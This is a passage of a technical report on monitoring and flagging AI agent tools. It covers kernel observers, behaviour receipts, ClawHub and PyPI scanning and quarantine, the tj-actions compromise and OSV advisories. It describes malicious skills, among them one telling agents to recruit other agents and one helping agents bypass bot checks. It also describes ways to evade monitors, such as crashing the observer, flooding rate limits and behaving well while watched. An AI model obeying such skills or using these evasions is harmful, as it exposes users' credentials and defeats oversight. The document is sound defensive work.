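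Datadog's kill report is a useful model. It gives the times at which the process started, the rule matched, the agent sent the signal and the process exited. For SIGKILL, Datadog may delay the report until the process has exited so that the times are accurate. The status can show that a kill was only partial, which matters when some processes survive. The `ttr` field measures the time from the start of the process to its exit, so for an MCP server that had been running all morning, it would be several hours even if the kill took 10 milliseconds. The time from the match to the exit is more useful.

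For the 10-millisecond decision, the final entry of a behaviour receipt could be:

```json
{"action":"kill","detected_ms":0,"event":3,"exited_ms":11,"killed_ms":10,"operation":"completed","survivors":0}
```

The `operation` field distinguishes what happened to the read from what happened to the process. Without it, a reader might assume that the kill had prevented event 3.

Some Tetragon settings could make a receipt misleading. The `NoPost` action carries out a rule without recording an event. In the documentation's example, a rule makes `/etc/passwd` appear not to exist, and the log does not record the attempt. A refused attempt to read a secret is one of the most valuable entries in a receipt, so operators should avoid `NoPost` when generating receipts.

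Tetragon can also limit how often it records repeated events, and it compares only the first 40 bytes of each argument to check whether two events are the same. Events on two different files deep inside the same folder could therefore appear as one.

A receipt should state the policy's mode as well as its digest, because the digest doesn't show whether the policy was enforced. Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode* describes two modes, one that carries out a policy's actions and one that only monitors. An operator can change the mode while the policy is loaded, and the change overrides the setting in the policy file. The same file could therefore block a read on Monday and only record it on Tuesday, with no change to its hash.

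### When the observer fails

If the observer crashes, the operator can let tools continue unwatched (failing open), which keeps work moving but gives an attacker a reason to crash the observer. The operator can instead stop the tools until the observer is running again (failing closed). This protects the secrets, but every observer fault then causes an outage.

Tetragon has an option that keeps policies active in the kernel after its main process exits. A rule that blocks access to the cloud keys would still work, but Tetragon can't record events until the process restarts. The receipt should give the start and end of this gap in the record. Any comparison outside the kernel would also stop, so the operator may want to pause the tool until Tetragon is back.

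For containers, a separate program can contact Tetragon before the container starts, so that the policy applies from the beginning. The operator chooses whether a container may start if Tetragon doesn't respond. If not, Tetragon's own container has to be exempt, or neither it nor the other containers could start. For release-notes, blocking the start seems right, because a delay would do Ana little harm and the tool runs on a machine that holds her cloud keys.

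Tetragon can also be set to limit how much it records. It then stops reporting certain events from a group of processes that produces too many, and adds one entry when reporting stops and another when it resumes. A tool could trigger the limit by starting thousands of harmless programs, so a receipt that covers a period when reporting was stopped should count as incomplete.

Automatic kills may also need a limit. If Datadog kills the same program or container too often within a set period, it suspends further kills until the period ends. This prevents an endless cycle of restarts and kills, but a malicious tool that the client keeps restarting might eventually run without being killed. It would be safer to stop restarting the tool once the limit is reached.

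### Blocking at once or observing first

Wazuh, which makes open-source security software, advises operators to collect events and adjust the rules before enforcing them. It argues that "blocking legitimate work is as costly as missing an attack". Rice also recommends testing policies in monitoring mode. The results for agent skills support some caution. SkillGuard blocked some legitimate work. Enforcing `allowed-tools` lists as incomplete as those Pandey and colleagues found would also break many harmless skills.

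But the two errors rarely do equal harm. If a rule wrongly stops release-notes, Ana has to write a summary herself. If monitoring mode lets it steal her keys, the attacker may get into her company's cloud account after the first run. Observing a tool first also offers little protection if it behaves well until a chosen date. If it steals during the observation period, an operator who builds the rules from recorded events may list the theft as normal behaviour.

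Each Tetragon policy has its own mode, so operators can enforce some rules while only monitoring others. From the first run, they can block access to files that a tool has no reason to open, such as cloud keys its manifest doesn't list. Rules for ordinary files and new hosts, where false alarms are more likely, can start in monitoring mode.

Splitting a task into stages can make strict rules practical. Rice gives the example of Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy needs the network to download its database, but a compromised version used the network to steal credentials. Rice's workflow downloads the database in one job and runs the scan in another, where a rule can forbid all connections by Trivy without breaking anything because the scan doesn't need them. Rice also suggests keeping the policies in a separate repository, so that a proposed change to the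 code can't weaken them.

### Choosing a response

A violation doesn't always justify killing the tool. The responses below range from mild to severe.

| Response | Example for release-notes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | It writes an unlisted temporary file | Any harm goes ahead |
| Refuse one operation | It tries to read the cloud keys | It can try another route |
| Pause for approval | It contacts a new host that may be legitimate | The user may approve out of habit |
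| Kill | It reads the keys and contacts an unknown address | Work may be left half done |
| Quarantine | The same version does this on several machines | Every user loses the tool |

After a refusal, the tool's own code determines what happens next. An honest tool may report the error, crash or continue without the file, depending partly on which error the kernel returns. If the error says that the file doesn't exist, an honest tool might try to create a new one, so "operation not permitted" is usually the better error to return.

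Pausing a system call to ask the user is hard because an eBPF program can't hold the call open while it waits for an answer. Tetragon could send a signal that suspends the process, but that signal, like SIGKILL, would take effect only after the call had run. It is simpler to refuse the operation, ask the user, and let the tool try again if the user agrees. The agent should not answer for the user, because a poisoned web page may have caused the request.

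Datadog can quarantine a suspicious tool by dropping network traffic from its process or cgroup, either automatically or when an analyst requests it. This cuts off an upload in progress without killing the process, so an investigator can still examine it in memory. The filter only monitors traffic by default, so the rule has to specify `drop`. Datadog limits how many dropped packets it reports individually and keeps a separate count, which the receipt should include.

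The operator should then block the tool by the hash of its code, so that neither the agent nor a colleague can start the same version again. Blocking only the name would also stop a repaired version and would fail to stop the same code under a different name.

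## ClawHub and PyPI: flagging a tool before others install it

Ana can block one version of release-notes on her own computers, but other people can still install it until its registry warns them or stops serving it. ClawHub (the skill marketplace) and PyPI (the main public registry for Python packages) can do both. Neither appears to use behaviour receipts from users' machines, though receipts could supply evidence that their current checks lack.

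### How ClawHub began scanning skills

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in early 2026. Its users share skills through ClawHub, and attackers soon began sharing malicious ones there. Koi, the company that exposed `postmark-mcp`, audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace on 1 February and found 341 malicious ones. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, 335 of them belonged to one campaign. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious.

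OpenClaw responded within a week; Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February. OpenClaw said that ClawHub would pack each skill into a ZIP file in a consistent way, compute the file's hash and look it up in VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. If VirusTotal had no analysis on record, ClawHub would upload the skill, and a language model would summarise what its code does. ClawHub would approve benign skills automatically, add a warning to suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would rescan every active skill daily.

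OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill with such instructions, `cgallic/wake-up`, which is presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. It instructs the agent to recruit other agents and counts the resulting "infections".

### What the labels rest on

ClawHub now gives each release one of four results, defined in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings first, "Warn" means there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means "do not install". Two more labels cover audits that are unfinished or failed. A separate risk level, from low to high, describes how much the skill could affect when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts may therefore get "Review"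 and medium risk without anyone suspecting its author.

The result comes from ClawScan, OpenClaw's own audit system. A language model reviews the skill's files, its declared permissions and the findings of other scanners to check whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. One of those scanners, Tencent's A.I.G, can't inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub sensibly rejects any skill that contains it.

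ClawHub's *Agent Safety Monitor* (2026), the audit of a skill advertised as stopping misbehaving agents, notes that ClawScan doesn't execute skills. Reading the code was enough in that case, since it only analysed log files and couldn't stop anything. But, like SkillFortify, an audit that doesn't run the skill can miss an address that the skill assembles while running.

According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the install command refuses to install a community skill labelled malicious. For a skill labelled "Review", it prints the audit summary and a link, then continues. If an agent runs the command, the summary may go unread. Skills from official publishers skip the check, so an attacker who stole an official publisher's account would avoid it too.

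An organisation can add a stricter check through its own install policy. If the policy returns a warning, OpenClaw asks the user to type the skill's name before it continues. If no user is present, the installation stops unless someone has approved it in advance.

### How often three scanners disagreed

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills, using a snapshot from 31 May 2026. The scanners were VirusTotal, a static analyser that searches for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 82% of those had a flag from only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills compared. For any pair of scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged.

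The scanners disagree mainly because they examine different things. The table shows how often each one flagged a skill, overall and within two groups that ClawScan had rated.

| Scanner | What it examines | All skills | Rated suspicious (25,504) | Rated malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, compared with known malware and reputation data | 8% | 13% | 73% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 7% | 12% | 13% |
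| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 49% | 75% | 7% |

VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in a bundled file, while SkillSpector looks for skills with broad or poorly explained access. A skill that syncs meeting notes using the user's own login got SkillSpector's maximum score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill disclosed what it did. Of the 206 malicious skills, 50 had no flag from any scanner, and for those ClawScan had relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

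OpenClaw's audit page used to list VirusTotal among the public checks, but now lists A.I.G instead. A.I.G looks for vulnerabilities in agent instructions, so it may not cover known malware as VirusTotal did.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. ClawScan's ratings are automated and use the scanners' findings as an input, so some agreement between a scanner and the final rating is built in. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, though their finding that no single scanner is sufficient does not favor NVIDIA's product.

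*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared a similar set of scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills. A scanner based on a language model found 61% of the marked skills, VirusTotal found 25% and static analysis found 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These results apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files could be recovered, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

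### Why most flagged tools may be harmless

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few tools are harmful. Suppose that 1 tool in 100 is harmful, and that a rule flags 90% of harmful tools and 5% of harmless ones. In a registry of 10,000 tools, 100 are harmful and the rule flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless tools:

```
share of flagged tools that are harmful = 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%
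```

So about 85% of the flagged tools are harmless, even though the rule is right about 95% of harmless tools.

The share of flagged tools that are harmful depends heavily on how common harmful tools are. Koi's audit in February found that about 12% of skills were malicious, and at that rate 71% of flagged tools would be harmful. By the end of May, ClawScan rated only 0.3% of skills malicious, which would reduce the share to about 5%. Flags therefore become less reliable when a registry removes most of its malware, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

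The same effect limits what Xiong and Zhang's results show. About 67% of the language-model scanner's flags were correct, but their figures imply that around 39% of the skills in the pool should have been flagged. If that share were only 1% and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. In the table, both checks have the error rates from the example.

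| Rule for flagging | Harmful tools flagged | Harmless tools flagged | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either of two independent checks | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two independent checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both, but half of the false alarms are shared | 81 | 248 | 25% |

The calculation is easy to repeat using odds. A harmful tool is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a tool is harmful by 18. Those odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one flag and reach 324 to 99 after two, which is about a 77% chance that the tool is harmful. However, requiring both flags misses 19 of every 100 harmful tools instead of 10.

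The last row is probably more realistic, because the same harmless feature may trigger two checks. In the data from Koc and colleagues, static analysis and SkillSpector both flagged 3,511 skills. If their flags were unrelated, both would have flagged about 2,160 of the same skills. Some of the extra overlap may come from skills with real problems, but shared false alarms would also increase it.

Two checks can also differ too much. If ClawHub blocked only skills that both VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged, it would let through at least 192 of the 206 skills rated malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. A useful second check looks for the same harm in different evidence, as receipts could. A scanner might find code in release-notes that appears to read cloud keys, and receipts would show whether the code actually does so on users' machines. Both checks could still raise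 a false alarm over, for instance, a backup tool that is supposed to copy those keys.

### How PyPI stops installation during a review

A registry has to decide what to do while it is still unsure whether a project is harmful. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project they consider potentially suspicious, which prevents people from installing it. For example, they quarantined the library `aiocpa` in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

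*PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025) proposed a standard way for Python registries to publish such a status so that other software can read it. The Python community accepted the proposal in July 2025, and PyPI (2025) introduced it the following month. Installers can now tell a user that a project is in quarantine. The *Announcement* on the Python forum points out that companies running a private copy of the registry have to pass the status on themselves. Otherwise, their staff may never see it.

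Quarantine suits an unproven suspicion because, unlike deletion, it can be reversed. In the public discussion of *PEP 792*, one commenter worried that people would read the quarantined status as proof of malware, and asked for its description to say that it may be temporary. The concern was reasonable, since Socket's copy of *pypi-simple*, a library that reads these statuses, describes a quarantined project as "generally unsafe for use, e.g. due to malware".

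The status also applies to a whole project. PyPA's *Project Status Markers*, the current specification, gives each project exactly one status. If only the newest version of release-notes stole keys, quarantine would block the harmless older versions as well. ClawHub audits each release separately, but OpenClaw's *HTTP API* warns that a skill's moderation status comes from its latest version, so software that looks up an older version has to check whether the status applies to it.

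In the base-rate example, quarantining every tool after one flag would stop 495 harmless tools and 90 harmful ones. Waiting for two independent flags would stop 25 harmless tools and 81 harmful ones. Most users would probably accept that quarantine during a short review. This suggests that a single flag is usually better treated as a reason to investigate, unless the possible harm is severe.

### What a registry needs before it acts on users' receipts

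Suppose Ana and other users send ClawHub their receipts, which record release-notes reading `~/.aws/credentials`. ClawHub already lets signed-in users report a skill and name the version. A receipt would add a list of recorded events to that report, but ClawHub would need several safeguards before letting receipts trigger a flag.

Each receipt must identify the exact release by its hash. This is difficult because the ZIP file that ClawHub described hashing in February includes a file of publisher details and version history. Installed copies can contain a generated `skill-card.md`, which changes their hash. An observer on Ana's computer could therefore compute a different hash for the same skill. The registry could solve this by publishing a separate hash of the author's own files.

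ClawHub also needs evidence that a genuine observer recorded the events. A signature alone can't provide it, and many users' machines won't support hardware attestation. For receipts without attestation, ClawHub could run the same release in a sandbox with fake keys and check whether the same events recur.

Reproducing the event also protects against a subtler attack. A rival of the tool's author could run the real release-notes tool in a repository that contains a symbolic link to the credentials file. A genuine observer would record the tool opening that file, and every signature would verify, but the rival would have caused the event. Some malicious tools act only on selected machines, so if the sandbox doesn't reproduce the event, a person should read the code before the registry blocks the tool.

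The reports must come from independent machines with different owners. ClawHub originally hid a skill automatically once more than three users had reported it, so four accounts could have hidden a competitor's skill. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a queue of reports for moderators, who must write a note when they confirm or dismiss a report. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that people who abuse reporting may face action against their accounts. Clean receipts shouldn't cancel out a violation, because a malicious author can supply them too.

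Most skills may have too few receipts to count. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments, and half had at most 515 downloads. If one download in a hundred led to a shared receipt, half the skills would have about five receipts or fewer. Pooled receipts would therefore help mainly with popular skills, and checking rarely used ones would still depend on scanners and sandbox runs.

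The author needs notice of the flag and enough detail to respond. ClawHub sets a good model by letting a publisher download the stored scan results for the exact version it blocked. When a flag is based on a receipt, the notice should include the event and the missing manifest entry, but not the reporter's identity or private file names. If the registry suspects theft, it should pause installation before it notifies the author. Otherwise, the author would have time to publish a clean version and remove the evidence.

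An honest author also needs a way to appeal. OpenClaw says that moderators can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive, and it tells publishers to give the exact version when they appeal. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal. Often the right result will be a new release with a corrected manifest. But an author whose tool sends keys to a stranger shouldn't be able to clear the flag by adding the credentials file to the manifest.

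A provisional flag should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless a reviewer confirms or renews it. Otherwise, a false report could damage a tool until someone reviews it. A confirmed block on a hash should stay, because those files can never become harmless. A new release needs its own assessment, but the earlier finding should remain visible so that an author can't remove it by changing the version number.

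### Wording a flag

Most violations that receipts reveal will probably be mistakes or omissions, because skill authors so often publish incomplete tool lists. A label such as "suspicious" doesn't distinguish these from theft. For example, ClawHub's *SysClaw Reporting* skill sends error reports to a database, as its description says, and its scripts need a database password to do so. But its listing declared no credentials, so ClawHub displayed a banner about "suspicious patterns", while VirusTotal rated it benign. A notice that the skill needs an undeclared database password would have been more useful and fairer to its author.

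The label "malicious" can also mislead. One skill that ClawScan rated malicious openly helps an agent get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Koc and colleagues note that the person who installs it may not be the victim. A marketplace can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill, but the user should know whether it was refused because it threatens their own data or because it breaks the marketplace's rules.

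A flag should therefore state what someone observed, in which version, and what the registry has confirmed. For release-notes, the wording could change as the evidence improves:

| Evidence | Wording of the flag | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts show a connection to an unlisted address | "Undeclared behaviour: connects to 203.0.113.7, which its manifest doesn't list." | Allowed with a notice |
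| Independent receipts also show it reading cloud keys | "Under review: reads cloud keys without declaring it. We have not confirmed why." | Paused |
| A reviewer confirms that the code sends the keys to that address | "Malicious: sends cloud keys to 203.0.113.7." | Blocked |

Registries need to word the status of unflagged tools with the same care. The commenter on PEP 792 who worried about the word "quarantined" also warned that marking some projects as bad might lead people to believe everything else on PyPI is safe. A registry that pools receipts could write "no undeclared behaviour in 40 runs by 12 organisations" instead of "safe", though that statement would also have been true of `postmark-mcp` while it was copying its users' email.

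## The tj-actions compromise: from an unexpected connection to a public advisory

A registry's flag warns people who are about to install a tool, but those who have already run it need a public advisory that explains which versions were harmful, what they may have lost and what to do next. In March 2025, one unexpected network connection led to such an advisory in less than eleven hours.

The software was tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that lists the files a proposed code change affects. GitHub Actions runs automated build and test jobs, called workflows, and an action is a ready-made step that a workflow can include. No AI agent chose to call this action, but it is the nearest worked example because it shares most of the parts of an agent's tool call. Like an MCP server, it was third-party code that ran close to other people's secrets, and a separate observer recorded what it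 did. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, also found that the attacker first targeted Coinbase's agentkit, which lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions.

### How 361 versions changed at once

A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, such as `v35`. The tag points to a commit, which is a saved state of the code identified by a hash. Anyone with write access to the repository can move the tag to another commit. The attacker had stolen an access token for the bot account that helped maintain the project. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tags that then pointed to one malicious commit, `0e58ed8`. Workflows that used these tags ran the attacker's code even though nobody had edited the workflows.

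Gil and colleagues traced the token back through two other open-source projects to a theft in December 2024. They also note that GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for free-tier accounts, so it wouldn't have shown the switch.

StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring for build jobs, alerted the public to the compromise. Its product, Harden-Runner, had recorded the network connections of earlier runs and flagged a new one. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) gives the company's account and recommends replacing the action with StepSecurity's own version. The company had a commercial interest in the story, but others confirm the main facts. Esler and Gil and colleagues agree on when the tags moved, and The Record's *GitHub restores code following malicious changes to tj-actions tool* reports that GitHub confirmed the removal and repair.

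| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March, 15:10 | Coinbase's workflow runs a malicious version made for that target |
| 14 March, 16:37 | Coinbase removes the workflow after a security report |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker moves all the tags |
| 14 March, 20:01 | Harden-Runner flags the connection |
| 14 March, about 23:00 | StepSecurity reports that most versions are compromised |
| 15 March, 06:30 | GitHub publishes its advisory |
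| 15 March, 14:00 | GitHub removes the action |
| 15 March, 22:00 | GitHub restores a clean copy |
| 18 March | CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes an alert |

StepSecurity has given conflicting times for its discovery of the compromise. Sharma's post now says the company had confirmed it by 17:00, but an abstract of its conference talk, reposted as *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* (2026), puts the first alert three hours later. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes an earlier version of Sharma's post that gives 23:00, a time that fits the other evidence better.

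The malicious code was available for about 21 hours, 18 of them after the alert. StepSecurity may not have been the first to notice the campaign, because an outside researcher had already warned Coinbase about the targeted version of the attack.

### The connection was only part of the attack

On Linux, the malicious code used `curl` to download a Python script from `gist.githubusercontent.com`, a GitHub address where anyone can publish files, and ran it with administrator rights. The script copied the memory of the `Runner.Worker` process, which holds a workflow's secrets. The malicious code then picked out the secrets, encoded them twice in base64 and printed them in the build log.

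Base64 is a reversible way of writing data as plain text. GitHub normally hides known secrets in logs, but it didn't detect them in this form, so in public repositories anyone could read the log and decode the secrets.

The flagged connection downloaded the script, which exposed the secrets by printing them to the log. Sharma found no evidence that the code sent them to a remote address. An investigator who mistook the connection for the theft might have searched for an upload while the secrets remained publicly visible in the log.

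A behaviour receipt could have recorded more of the attack than the network alert did:

| Event | How it would look |
|---|---|
| Started `curl`, `sudo` and `python3` | Unusual for a tool that lists changed files |
| Connected to `gist.githubusercontent.com` | New compared with earlier runs |
| Opened the memory of `Runner.Worker` | Strong evidence of an attempt to steal secrets |
| Wrote text to the build log | Normal, because most steps do this |

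Linux presents a process's memory as a file under `/proc`, so an observer that records file opens would include the third event. An attacker can avoid the connection by embedding the exploit code instead of downloading it, which *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* (Kurmi, 2025) lists among the attackers' techniques. An observer that watches only the network would miss that version.

### Comparing a run with earlier runs

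The action had no manifest. Harden-Runner compared the action's connections with a baseline recorded from earlier runs. According to Kurmi, `gist.githubusercontent.com` had not appeared in thousands of runs, so one connection to it was enough to trigger an alert.

This method needs nothing from the tool's author, and an attacker who takes over the author's account can't rewrite the baseline. A manifest stored next to the code is more exposed, because whoever moved the tags could have added the new address to it in the same commit. The comparison would then have shown no violation unless the operator had kept the old manifest or set a narrower policy.

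| Situation | Comparison with a manifest | Comparison with past behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The author declared nothing | Impossible | Possible after enough runs |
| The tool runs for the first time | Can find a violation | Has nothing to compare |
| The tool has stolen keys since its first run | Finds it if the access is undeclared | Treats the theft as normal |
| An attacker changes the code and the manifest | May miss it | Can find the new behaviour |
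| The tool uses a declared host for the first time | No violation | Probably a false alarm |

A baseline also takes time to build. *Baseline*, in StepSecurity's GitLab documentation, calls a project's behaviour stable only after 100 runs without a change, and unstable if it has changed in the last 50 runs. If Ana ran release-notes once a day, she would wait more than three months for a stable baseline.

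Many agent tools might never have a stable baseline. A build job repeats nearly the same steps each time, but a model picks different arguments for each task, and a tool that fetches web pages may contact new hosts every day. Even if only 1 run in 50 contacted a new legitimate host, the chance of 100 runs in a row without one would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. Past behaviour is therefore a better baseline for a narrow tool such as release-notes than for a web browser or a shell.

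New behaviour is often harmless, too. In April 2025, Harden-Runner flagged connections to `release-assets.githubusercontent.com` at several customers at once (Akhigbe, 2025, *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to release-assets.githubusercontent.com Across Multiple Customers*). StepSecurity asked GitHub, which confirmed that it had started using the address to deliver files. In another case, StepSecurity traced unexpected connections to a configuration error by GitHub.

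The April and March alarms looked much alike because both involved a new address under `githubusercontent.com`. Seeing the April change at many customers didn't show whether it was an attack, because a compromised action would also affect many customers at once. The programs involved were more informative. In April, ordinary build tools such as `node` and `go` connected while downloading packages, whereas in March `curl` fetched a script and passed it straight to Python with administrator rights.

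GitHub lists `*.githubusercontent.com` as a single entry in its published addresses. An operator who copied that entry into a policy would have avoided the false alarm in April but allowed the attacker's download in March. A policy that named only the hosts the workflow needed would have blocked the attacker's download, but also some legitimate ones when GitHub added an address.

### What an advisory needs beyond one receipt

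A receipt describes one run on one machine. To act on it, other people need to know whether they ran the same code, whether anyone else has confirmed the behaviour, and how to repair the damage.

The version number did not reliably identify the code, because `v35` referred to harmless code on 13 March, malicious code on 14 March and harmless code again by the end of 15 March. The commit hash was reliable, and Kurmi reports that organisations that used it instead of a tag to refer to the action were not affected. The exception would be anyone who had switched to the malicious commit itself, and GitHub's advisory tells such users to update immediately.

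Someone other than the reporter should be able to reproduce the events. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, includes a short workflow that runs the malicious commit. Sharma published a similar test with Harden-Runner, but its settings disabled `sudo`, which the malicious code needed to run its script. The test may therefore be better evidence of the download than of the theft. Both tests depend on a script hosted at an outside address and would fail if the owner removed that script. An advisory should record the hash of any such file, and investigators should keep a copy.

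More than 23,000 repositories used the action, and the advisory describes them all as affected. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports a narrower count by the security company Endor Labs. Of 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, 614 ran the workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Some of the others had used a commit hash or had run the workflow before the tags moved. Receipts containing the commit hash would have separated these groups without anyone having to read the logs.

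The damage also depended on which secrets leaked. GitGuardian notes that the tokens GitHub creates for each job have limited permissions by default and expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. Cloud keys can last much longer, and The Record reports that the security company Wiz found valid ones among the leaked secrets.

Removing the action stopped further leaks but did not remove the secrets already in the logs. GitHub's advisory recommends checking the logs of runs from 14 and 15 March, decoding suspicious text and replacing any exposed secrets. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) gives similar advice, but recommends looking for projects that used the action between 12 March and noon UTC on 15 March. According to Sharma's timeline, GitHub removed the action two hours later, so a search limited to those times could have missed the last affected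 runs.

**Contact with the maintainer.** Gil and colleagues say that StepSecurity reported the incident to the tj-actions project. A maintainer can confirm a finding and publish a repair, but if someone may have taken over the maintainer's account, a private message might reach only the attacker. The reporter should therefore also contact the registry or hosting service. In this case, GitHub suspended the accounts involved and restored them after confirming that the malicious changes were gone and the source of the compromise was secure.

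A public advisory can include evidence of an attack without exposing the victims. A list of the repositories with leaked secrets would have helped their owners, but thieves could also have used it to find the right logs. StepSecurity avoided this problem by demonstrating the attack in its own test repository. For release-notes, the investigator could run the harmful version in a sandbox with fake cloud keys and publish that receipt instead of Ana's. The victims could receive their own details privately.

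Investigators need a way to withdraw the notice, because they make mistakes and because a rival can stage a violation, as the earlier symbolic-link example showed. The notice therefore needs a permanent identifier, so that a correction reaches everyone who received the original.

### Writing the advisory as an OSV record

OSV is a format for vulnerability records that both people and software can read. A program can compare a list of installed packages with these records and warn about any matches. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the format, according to OpenSSF's *OSV Schema*. *Open Source Vulnerability format* lists its fields, most of which match something an advisory needs.

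| What the reader needs | OSV field | GitHub's advisory for tj-actions |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | `affected.package` | `tj-actions/changed-files`, under GitHub Actions |
| Its versions | `affected.versions` or `affected.ranges` | Everything before 46.0.1 |
| The exact code | Commits in a Git range, otherwise text | The malicious commit, in the text |
| How to reproduce it | `details` | A test workflow |
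| The impact | `severity` and `details` | 8.6 out of 10, with the types of secret at risk |
| The remedy | `fixed` and `details` | Version 46.0.1, and instructions for replacing secrets |
| Other names for the incident | `aliases` | CVE-2025-30066 |
| Whether it still stands | `withdrawn` | Not withdrawn |

The format has no dedicated field for contact with the maintainer, so that has to go in the text too.

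An advisory's structured fields can omit details that its text includes. The version range in GitHub's advisory marks every version before 46.0.1 as affected, but the text says that the restored tags are safe. Software that reads only the range would still warn a user of `v45` about code that is now clean. The range fields in OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025) hold versions or commits, not dates, so its text explains that the tags were affected on 14 and 15 March.

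Suppose release-notes is a Python package and investigators have confirmed the harmful behaviour in version 1.4.0. The main fields of its record could be:

```json
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-2026-1",
  "published": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
  "summary": "release-notes 1.4.0 reads cloud keys and contacts an undeclared address",
  "details": "Two parties reproduced this with fake keys. Replace any keys the tool could read.",
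  "affected": [{
    "package": {"ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "release-notes"},
    "versions": ["1.4.0"]
  }],
  "database_specific": {"package_sha256": "(hash of the package file)"}
}
```

The summary mentions the read and the connection but not a theft, because the events alone don't prove one. If a reviewer reads the code and confirms that it sends the keys, the publisher can change the summary and update `modified`. The version list includes only 1.4.0, so users of older versions won't receive a false warning. The hash goes in `database_specific`, where each database can add its own fields, but other software may not read that field.

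If the finding turns out to be wrong, the publisher enters the date in the `withdrawn` field. On OSV's public website, a withdrawn record no longer appears in searches, but anyone with its identifier can still open it and see that it no longer applies. Deleting it would leave people who had saved the warning with no explanation.

OpenSSF's list of covered ecosystems includes npm, PyPI and GitHub Actions, so the format already suits MCP servers that developers publish as ordinary packages. The list doesn't include ClawHub or any other skill marketplace. An advisory for a skill would first need an agreed name for its marketplace and a rule for identifying versions. Without them, two databases might describe the same skill in ways that software can't match.

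### Package Analysis and malicious-packages

Two OpenSSF projects cover the steps from observing an ordinary package's behaviour to publishing a record of it. Package Analysis installs and loads packages from public registries in a sandbox, and records the files they access, the addresses they contact and the commands they run. It is also meant to track changes in a package's behaviour over time, to help identify when a harmless package turns malicious. StepSecurity's baseline uses the same idea, but Package Analysis runs packages in a test environment before most users install the new version.

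Someone still has to decide whether the recorded behaviour is malicious, because many packages download files or start programs during installation for good reasons. The malicious-packages project collects the findings in a public repository as OSV records, with identifiers that begin with `MAL`. It accepts reports from Package Analysis and outside researchers, and keeps withdrawn reports separate from current ones. OSV's database imports the records, so a scanner on a developer's computer can warn about a package the developer has never heard of.

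Neither project requires a signed behaviour receipt, though receipts could supply leads about tools that misbehave only on certain machines.

This collection also includes the record for `postmark-mcp`, MAL-2025-47604. The package's backdoor acted only when an agent sent an email, so installing and loading the package in a sandbox wouldn't have triggered it. But once the record existed, a scanner could warn its users based on the package's name and version alone.
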